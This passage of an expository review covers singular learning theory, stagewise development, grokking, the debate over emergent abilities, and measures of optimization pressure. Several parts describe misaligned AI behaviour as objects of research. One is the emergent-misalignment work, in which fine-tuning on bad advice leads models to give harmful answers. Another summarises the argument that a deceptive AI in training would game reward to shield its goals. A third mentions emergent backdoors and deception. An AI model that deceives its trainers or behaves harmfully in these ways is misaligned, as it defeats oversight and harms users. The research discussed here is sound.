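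The results for the Bayesian learner are strong evidence, because the theory predicted them from quantities calculated in advance. The staircases are weaker evidence for the hypothesis. In them, training moves to solutions with lower loss and higher complexity, which is the condition for a Bayesian transition, but other theories predict the same direction. In deep linear networks, training tends to pass near a series of saddle points, each with lower loss and a more complex solution than the last, and mathematicians can explain much of this from the motion of the weights alone.

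### From transitions to stages

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024; published 2025) applied the idea to larger networks. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and the two-layer design in which Anthropic had studied induction heads. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to solve regression problems from examples in its context. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and treated plateaus in the estimates as boundaries between "developmental stages".

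Each model developed in five stages. In the first, which lasted 900 steps, the language model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases and begun to use the positions of tokens. Heads that attend to the previous token developed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

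The stage in which induction heads formed was therefore as long as all the training before it, so it is hard to call it a jump. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, and "stage" doesn't imply a sudden change. Carroll, one of Hoogland's co-authors, also described the earlier toy-model paper as a study of "stagewise development", although its title and abstract use the term phase transitions.

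Hoogland and colleagues are careful about how they connect the stages to the theory, saying that an analogy with Bayesian learning informed their method and that the general connection "remains to be understood". The word "Drives" in the title is harder to defend, because they leave to future work whether the geometry of the loss causes the changes in the model. They also found the boundaries between stages first and then looked for changes in behaviour, which makes a match easier to find. In their favour, other training runs gave similar boundaries, and standard measures of curvature didn't reveal the boundaries in the regression model.

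The coefficient fell in some stages, whereas it rises in a Bayesian transition like the example above. It fell while the language model's previous-token heads were developing, and in two late stages of the regression model's training. In those late stages, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. Murfet has said that in mid-2023 he predicted stages in which the coefficient falls while the loss stays steady, since lowering the coefficient also lowers the free energy. The prediction counts in the theory's favour, but it doesn't explain when such a stage should start, because at equal loss a lower coefficient gives a lower free energy at every sample size.

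A critic of the programme thought two factors explained the stages more simply: each ability of a small language model develops along its own S-shaped curve, and some abilities depend on components that form earlier, so they appear in order. The critic also doubted that the abilities people worry about most would appear in a few clean transitions, and expected them to develop across much of the network at once.

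Murfet discussed a similar problem in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He suggested that the loss curves of large language models look smooth because the models learn many unrelated things at once. One part of a model might be stuck on a plateau while another steadily memorized the names of US presidents, so the total loss would keep falling. His group had therefore begun to estimate the coefficient for one part of a network at a time, with all other weights frozen. He said it was still unclear whether the theory's transitions matter in very large models.

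### Sample size and training time

The free-energy formula includes the number of examples, n, but not training time. As n grows, an ideal Bayesian learner updates the probability of every possible set of weights, however far apart they are. A network in training has one set of weights, which changes in small steps and can get stuck. Murfet told Filan that applying predictions about sample size to training steps was not "a theoretically justified step", though researchers can test whether it works.

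The number of training steps and the number of examples, n, increase together if the network sees each example only once. In grokking, however, the network sees the same examples repeatedly, so n is fixed while the behaviour changes. Even if training drew weights from exactly the distribution that a Bayesian learner would have, that distribution would stay the same at fixed n, so the formula would predict no transition.

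*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* makes this separation explicit. Memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss, but the generalizing ones have a lower coefficient. The theory therefore predicts which kind a Bayesian learner should prefer, but not when training will move from one to the other. The paper studies the timing by experiment and finds that estimates of the coefficient made from the training data alone track the start of generalization.

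Graphite, for example, has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds don't turn into graphite on human timescales because the atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier. The difference in free energy determines which form is more stable, while the barrier largely determines how long the change takes.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a hypothesis modelled on Arrhenius's law for the speed of chemical reactions. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada considered consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. The formula as printed also implies an upward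 slope if its inverse temperature is positive, so the downward slope is hard to count as support for the hypothesis.

A second test used 60 copies of the toy model of superposition. The line sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions and downwards with another, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the barrier, not the difference between the two end states. These experiments don't estimate that height, so they test only a loose version of the analogy. Lakkapragada names a method for estimating it as a next step.

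### Skalse's criticism

In *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner favours low learning coefficients, but a function with a low coefficient isn't necessarily simple, as in the random-table model from the previous section.

Skalse's example is a polynomial model with 15 weights. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is the product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, which is the product of five. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant function is simpler, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient because more of the weights can vary without changing the function.

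The example doesn't quite work as stated. If there are enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of its five terms adds one half to the learning coefficient, however many weights the term multiplies together, so both functions have a learning coefficient of 5/2. The extra volume around x⁴ affects only the smaller logarithmic factor of the volume law. But Murfet accepted that some model must have the property Skalse wanted, as the random-table model does.

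Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than it needs can generalize at all. He agreed that it doesn't answer a separate question, why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. He had met people who believed it did, and he said Skalse's complaint about how enthusiasts had presented the theory was fair. Murfet saw the theory's value at that point in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse also expected it to help with phase shifts, and perhaps with grokking.

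Other replies defended the mathematics. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the coefficient does depend on the mapping from weights to functions, which Skalse had said the theory ignores. Liam Carroll thought the criticism applied to the theory's proponents, himself included, and not to Watanabe's theorems.

Skalse considered Bayesian learning and gradient descent similar in practice, and was less worried about the difference between them than some of the theory's supporters were. Murfet thought the difference was probably bigger than Skalse believed. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on the learning coefficient of modular addition networks, thought many people underestimated the difference, because networks that could generalize on modular addition still sometimes memorize.

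Even for a Bayesian learner, the formula is exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later critique, argues that with finite data the errors could be very large, perhaps exponentially large, in networks with many weights. Murfet considers this an empirical question and says the formula has worked surprisingly well in the toy model at fairly small sample sizes.

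### The programme in 2026

By September 2025, Jesse Hoogland was describing the programme mainly as a way to understand how training data shape a model's internal structure and, through it, the model's behaviour. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), he still presented the switch between regions as a first-order phase transition. He also said the approach treats ordinary training as an idealized Bayesian process and then checks the predictions against real networks, which leaves "some kind of gap".

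Later papers also distinguish Bayesian learning from ordinary training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to systems that learn from rewards, but describes it as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, draws the same distinction but adds that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are closer than they look, since gradient descent can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. It still follows the older usage of "phase transitions" for jumps in the estimated coefficient during training.

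Some researchers now avoid the question of timing. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the weights at one moment in training and builds a "local Bayesian model" from nearby weights, so researchers can study the network at that moment without explaining why training brought it there.

Finding the structure behind each transition has also proved more complicated than originally hoped. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a sharp change in a model's loss or accuracy doesn't imply that any single component changed sharply. A researcher who traces the change to particular components may therefore correctly find only gradual growth. The two-factor example behaves this way to some extent, since each weight grows at a steady percentage rate through most of the plateau.

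A theory of a phase transition during training has to start from how the weights change. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends tracking the hidden quantities that change before the visible transition, writing a small dynamical model of them, and testing that model by intervening in training.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, took much of this approach with a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that training keeps the weights within a 19-dimensional part of the weight space, and found by experiment that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. By analyzing motion in these three dimensions, they found that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling a long context should therefore make the head take about four times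 as long to appear, a prediction that can't be derived from the free-energy formula.

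## Sudden changes with model size and in fine-tuning

The transitions in the previous section occur in one network as it trains. Researchers also use "phase transition" for differences between finished networks of different sizes, and for changes in a finished network during fine-tuning.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small language models lack it and large ones have it. Test scores stay near the level of random guessing until the computation used in training reaches some threshold, and then rise well above that level. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

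Wei and colleagues write that such a change is "also known as a phase transition", meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. The physicist's definition doesn't require the change to be unforeseen. Boiling is a phase transition, though people have known the boiling point of water for centuries. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, nevertheless describes this view of language models as "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. They supplied an operational measure, a test score plotted against computation, but didn't propose a free energy or an equation for predicting where the threshold should fall.

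The threshold also differs between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Better training data or a different architecture may explain this, so the number of weights isn't a control parameter in the way temperature is for a magnet.

The comparison mattered for safety because an ability that appears without warning might be dangerous. Wei and colleagues wrote that risks could emerge in the same way, including hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content. They also gave an example of how a reassuring negative result can stop holding as models grow. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the reason. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights, without the major architectural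 change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

The apparent jumps also "catalyzed recent interest in phase-transition analogies", according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

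| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer but hardly changes the score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect accounts for many of the reported jumps. They assumed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of weights, N, grows. If the loss is (c/N)^a, with c and a constant, the chance of getting L tokens right is

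exp(−L(c/N)^a).

Multiplying the number of tokens by ten has the same effect in this formula as dividing N by 10^(1/a). If a is one half, a model needs a hundred times as many weights to do as well on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer. On a logarithmic scale of model size, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The curve can still look abrupt, because it starts out almost flat and researchers often have only a few models to plot.

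The published data on addition show how much the gaps in size between models matter. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a much-cited result that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer had three independent digits, these scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The data include no model between the last two, although the larger has more than thirteen times as many weights as the smaller.

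Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored each answer by the number of edits needed to correct it, instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets one in a thousand right would usually score zero.

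Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in it appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's most probable choice was correct. They then deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks, which weren't known for sudden jumps. One network family's accuracy on handwritten digits rose smoothly with size, but its score rose sharply when they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly.

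This last experiment is good evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it can't show that scoring rules created every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming emergent abilities are impossible in language models.

### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the answer isn't a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A model gets no credit if it assigns a probability of 26% to the right option and 27% to a wrong one, and full credit if those figures are reversed. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth.

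However, a smoother score may measure something else, as Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Suppose every question has four options and the correct one is equally likely to be in each position. A model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25% scores better, at 0.75, but neither model has learned anything about which answers go with which questions, and both would get a quarter of the questions right.

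Du and colleagues also plotted ability against a model's loss in pre-training, its initial training on general text, instead of against its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities emerge when this loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics don't remove it. This claim is stronger than Wei and colleagues' because it holds when the scoring rule changes and puts models of different sizes on one axis. It still describes only a bend in a curve, which has yet to be explained.

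Users may also care whether the whole answer is right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person, and a ten-step plan for an attack may fail if one step is wrong. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for such tasks, and over ten steps it rises from 0.35 to 0.90 when accuracy per step goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought their work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

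In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer suggested more boldly that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper's evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If a hazardous task needs ten correct steps, the danger can rise quickly even when a model improves smoothly on each step. Smooth progress helps predict this only if someone measures the individual steps and knows how to combine the results.

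### Whether anyone can forecast the jump

In the ten-token example, evaluators can't reliably forecast a model's score from per-token accuracy alone. They could measure that accuracy in small models, extrapolate it and raise the result to the tenth power, but this assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. A model with 90% accuracy per token makes one error per ten-token answer on average. Its score is zero if every answer contains exactly one error, but 90% if the errors are concentrated in answers that are wrong throughout.

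Wei and colleagues faced a similar limit. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored near chance, but they couldn't use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would jump. Du and colleagues' tipping point has the same limit if researchers can locate it only by testing models on both sides of it.

Another possibility is that a few general skills explain many of the jumps. Lu and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also quotes, attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. Krakauer and colleagues present the argument that if in-context learning improves predictably with size, it might be easier to forecast than each ability separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

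### What physicists and complexity scientists find missing

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, consider the dispute about sharp curves largely irrelevant. In their field, a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking its molecules. This doesn't require an abrupt change. Anyone claiming emergence in a language model would therefore have to identify new variables inside the network that similarly simplify predicting its behavior, and a rising test score doesn't identify any.

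They do allow for phase transitions as one route to emergence, but they ask for a control variable, an order parameter that responds to it, and a characteristic mathematical pattern near the transition. They reject one popular candidate, "double descent", in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because simple regression shows the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because it reports that the statistics of the weights change form at the peak of the error curve, which is evidence about the network's internal organization and not only about its error.

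The physicist Ross McKenzie made a similar complaint in *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a post on the blog Condensed Concepts. A new state of matter usually comes with an order parameter and a broken symmetry. A magnet has no preferred direction when hot and gains one as it cools. Finding the right order parameter has often taken brilliant insight, and nobody has found the equivalent for a language model's abilities. McKenzie points out that discontinuities exist only in an infinite system, so physicists need careful methods to show that data from finite simulations indicate a real transition. He isn't surprised that new abilities are hard to predict, because new states of matter are too, even though physicists understand those systems far better.

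The infinite-size condition is hard to apply to emergent abilities. A physicist can vary the field on magnets of several sizes and check whether the curve gets steeper as the magnets get larger. In Wei and colleagues' graphs, model size is already on the horizontal axis, so there is no separate size to increase to test whether the curve gets steeper.

Another use of the term avoids this difficulty. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes "Phase Transition Points" at which a model's performance collapses as engineers store its weights at lower and lower precision. Larger models tolerate more compression before they collapse. Because researchers can vary precision and model size separately, they could test whether the collapse also becomes steeper as models grow.

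### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident and reported it in 2025, calling it emergent misalignment.

Edward Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned regimes that could be detected in the weights. They trained a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One can picture the adapter's weights as an arrow whose tip moves during training. To find sudden turns, researchers start from the tip's current position and compare the direction to where it was five steps earlier with the direction to where it will be five steps later. If the tip is moving in a straight line, the two directions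 are opposite and the cosine of the angle between them is −1. A complete reversal gives +1, so a spike in the cosine marks a turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce both the behaviour and the signature. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also ran the sequence good, bad, good. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

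The misbehaviour appeared, as Betley and colleagues had found, but the signature didn't consistently track it. A spike occurred around step 200 of the first round of bad training but not in later rounds, and it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. The weights kept turning in different directions whether the model was getting better or worse. This is a failed replication with one base model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't show that the signature never works. The comparison is also imperfect because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores come from a larger one, although Rao and colleagues say they saw similar turning in both.

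About 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misaligned answers, and the model then resisted the second round of bad training. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again, and they concluded that length explained much of the rapid recovery. A researcher who saw only the first result might have thought the model was in a deep basin of good behaviour.

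The scoring-rule objection applies here too. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and its alignment grade was below 30 out of 100, so a shift in typical grades from 35 to 25 would look like a collapse in alignment. They point out that there is no smooth, well-calibrated measure of alignment to replace such cut-offs.

The misbehaviour may also spread in a partly predictable way. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the bad training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, so it overstates the typical strength, but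 they found the pattern in many layers. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average. These results help predict which prompts will be affected but not when during training the change will come, so they neither support nor refute a transition.

### Three uses of physics in 2026

Three papers from 2026 use the vocabulary of phase transitions, some much more ambitiously than others. Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (January 2026) is the most modest. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. DPO has a setting called β, which Pollanen treats as a control parameter. He trained three models, each with about 7 billion weights, at 13 values of β, starting from a fresh copy each time.

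He uses "phase transition" for three things that occur together: a qualitative change over a narrow range of β, strong dependence on the random seed near the boundary, and dependence on the path training took to a given β. He claims no critical exponents or mechanisms and writes that the physics vocabulary is "not a thermodynamic assertion", so a reader can check his claim without knowing any physics.

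Only Mistral-7B appeared to change sharply, and noise could explain that result. Its average margin in favour of the correct answer on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at every other value tested, including 0.009. The positive margins were between 0.04 and 0.16, while repeated runs at a nearby β varied with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A fairly flat, noisy curve close to zero would also change sign several times. In LLaMA-2-7B the logic margin stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

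The test of path dependence is more interesting, because a scoring rule can't explain a difference between two models scored the same way. One set of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02, then for 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic margin was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second. But the second set had twice as much training. A third set trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would show how much of the difference came from the path.

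Pollanen's label for β is also doubtful. He describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", but in the usual derivation of DPO, β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a larger β should mean less pressure to change. The measured curves are valid whichever reading is right, which is an advantage of an operational definition.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (June 2026), Samanta, Holtzman and West argue that alignment research should import physical theories to predict what training will do. Their example is crystallization. They compare a model fresh from pre-training to a liquid, because different wordings of a request produce very different distributions of answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, collapses these distributions onto one "seed". Later training then settles the crystal, concentrating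 probability on answers the seed already favoured.

They tested this picture on 15 tasks with a limited set of valid answers, such as choosing a random digit, rolling a die or naming a prime below 50. For two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, they compared the base model with the versions after each of three later training stages. They started the model's answer with each of 100 phrases, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

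After supervised fine-tuning, the 100 distributions became nearly identical and closely matched one that the base model had already produced, the seed. Samanta and colleagues then measured how much probability each later model gave to the seed's most likely answers, those that together made up 90% of its probability. This amount rose through training, ending 43% above the base model's level in OLMo 2 and 28% above it in Tulu 3, except when the task was to choose an integer from 1 to 500. In that task, the distributions still moved close to the seed, but probability didn't concentrate on the seed's most likely answers. Samanta and colleagues suggest that such a large set of answers needs a measure that accounts for similarity between answers.

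The collapse is clear, but it is less clear that crystallization explains it. Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after fine-tuning, by picking whichever of the base model's 100 distributions was closest to the fine-tuned model's, so some resemblance was guaranteed. Their finding that a seed from one model family matches the other has the same problem, because they picked that seed by its closeness to the other family's fine-tuned answers. A stronger test would identify the seed before fine-tuning, which they list as future work. They also had no versions of the model from partway through fine-tuning, so the data can't show whether the collapse was abrupt. So far the analogy has supplied names and questions, such as whether some kind of training could act like the additives that stop crystals from forming, but no equation for when the collapse should happen.

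Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, go further towards a formal model. In this November paper they treat the layers of a network as steps in time. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer changes the list. At each layer they summarize a whole document with two quantities:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)² / tr C².

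Here δ is the difference between the document's average token and that of the other documents, C describes how tokens vary within the document, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A high u means the document is easy to distinguish from others. The second quantity, d_C, is the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens vary. If they vary equally in k directions, d_C is k.

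As a document passes through the layers, it traces a path in the plane of u and d_C. In eight trained models from five families, the paths ended in a small region around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. In 156 networks with random weights, most paths drifted away, towards either large u and small d_C or small u and large d_C. Song and colleagues call the small region the working phase and the area around it the drifting phase. They drew the boundary between the two based on the data.

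They then describe the movement with an equation,

v_{t+1} = αv_t + F(x_t) + noise,

where x is the position in the plane on a logarithmic scale, v is the last step, F is an average push that depends only on position, and α measures how much of the last step carries over. In the random networks, α was about 0.29, and near the central point F pulled paths inwards in one direction and pushed them apart in another, like the two-multiplier example in the section on corrigibility. In the trained models, α was close to zero and F pulled inwards in both directions. This is nearer to evidence of an attractor than a picture of where the paths end, because it estimates whether deviations shrink. The pull is weak, though. At the estimated rate of 0.011 per layer, about 64% of a deviation would remain after 40 layers.

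Song and colleagues varied the estimation method in 18 ways, such as leaving out one architecture at a time, and the contrast between trained and random networks held each time. They also tested whether the coordinates were related to the text, and found that a combination of u and d_C predicted how well a simple classifier could tell which document a single token came from.

To study the transition, they followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through 19 versions saved during its training. It wasn't among the eight models used to define the working phase, so its arrival there is an independent test of the diagram. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer states in the working phase rose from almost none to the vast majority, and α fell from around 0.5 to near zero. The rate at which deviations shrink became positive but didn't jump.

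Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, but no saved version exists between those two steps, so the change could have been a jump or a smooth rise over 256 steps. The share of states in the working phase also fails as an order parameter at step 0, because 89% of states were already in that region before the model had learned anything. Song and colleagues assign the step 0 version to the drifting phase because its α was high and its path was still moving. They also model α as a mixture of one value for each phase, weighted by the share of states in each. This model reproduces the fall in α, but two quantities that change together between the same two versions would fit it fairly easily.

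The paper contains a prediction of the kind McKenzie asks for. The regions occupied by trained and random networks overlap in a band, and Song and colleagues expect this band to narrow as networks get deeper. They haven't tested this, and they followed only one size of model through training. Researchers could repeat the measurement on Pythia models of several sizes to see whether the change between the phases becomes sharper.

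## Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure has no agreed measure, unlike pressure in physics, which is force per unit area. Alignment writers have used the phrase for at least four kinds of process, which act on different things.

Sometimes the process is training by gradient updates. According to one argument about deceptive AI, a system capable enough to know that it is in training will try to get a high reward whatever its long-term goals are, because it expects training to change it otherwise. A small change to its goals would then leave its reward the same, so training puts no optimization pressure on the goals. "Pressure" here means the slope of the reward as some part of the network varies, and according to the argument this slope is zero for the goals. Soares similarly wrote that the well of capability leaves a system's goals as a free parameter.

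Others mean selection among finished candidates. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the phrase for a process in which a language model writes many replies and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Other writers mean an agent's own search. They worry about an AI system that looks for arguments to convince a person of something, and say that no belief is safe from that pressure if the search can go on without limit. The essay *the natural state is goodhart* applies the phrase to people, raising the concern that organizers of effective altruism conferences put optimization pressure into making connections and generating enthusiasm, which don't really track the movement's goals.

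A claim that is true of one of these processes can be false of another. Choosing the best of sixteen replies doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't give the model a new goal, but sixteen gradient updates might. Readers also interpret the term differently. When one alignment researcher wrote about optimization pressure in bits, commenters variously took it to mean how hard a model had to work, how far it had to generalize beyond its training data, and how much people would have to change the world.

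### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) introduced the idea of counting optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, so each additional bit halves p.

Suppose that someone wants ten coins to show as many heads as possible. Ten coins can land in 1,024 equally likely ways.

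| Heads | Outcomes at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

Ten coins all showing heads represent 10 bits of optimization. Turning one over loses 3.5 bits, because there are ten ways to get exactly nine heads.

The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing is optimizing. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the coins are weighted to land heads nine times in ten, ten heads will come up by chance 35% of the time and count for only 1.5 bits. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a rocket carrying samples home from another planet. The baseline could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere between the two planets, or only in places the rocket's fuel could take them. Altair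 writes that the choice depends on what one wants to measure against, and that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising its success will be.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of rival measures, thought choosing the baseline was the hardest part. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the baseline should reflect where a person is. But estimating how likely each outcome is in each place amounts to estimating how hard each task is, which is close to what the measure was supposed to provide. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores far more bits.

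The choice of ordering is another problem. Any particular sequence of ten coin flips has the same 1 in 1,024 chance, so it also scores 10 bits under an ordering that ranks it first. If observers may choose the ordering after seeing the outcome, any outcome can be scored as highly optimized. Altair conceded in a comment that the draft's framework has this problem, but he considered it solvable and had addressed it in another draft.

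Yudkowsky anticipated the objection and proposed a rule about description length. Saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what one observes, even after counting the bits needed to state the preference. Stating a preference for one arbitrary sequence of ten coins takes about ten bits, so it saves nothing. "As many heads as possible" also takes some bits to state, but it keeps saving bits if the next hundred coins land heads too. So the rule works best when there is more than one outcome to explain, and it turns an after-the-fact explanation into a prediction.

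A high score also isn't always evidence that an optimizer was present. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one.

The measure also doesn't depend on how the outcome came about. A person can turn ten coins to heads by hand in a few seconds. Someone who throws all ten until every coin lands heads will need 1,024 throws on average. The result is 10 bits in both cases. One commenter proposed using "power" for what Yudkowsky measures and "effort" or "pressure" for the resources the search uses, such as the number of rounds multiplied by the resources used in each. Many alignment writers don't make this distinction. Yudkowsky told another reader that he wasn't trying to measure effort, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be trivial for another.

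Because his measure uses only a ranking, the second-best of three equally likely outcomes always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to improve on this with utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is. One attempt bases the score on the share of the expected utility above the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though that outcome has no chance of happening.

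The review also covers a proposal by John Wentworth that turns utilities into probabilities, so that raising expected utility shortens a description measured in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions is then just their difference in utility, so multiplying all utilities by ten also multiplies the difference in bits by ten, even though the preferences stay the same. The review ends without settling on a measure of optimization.

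### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what it acts on. A house under construction, together with its builders, is an example, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

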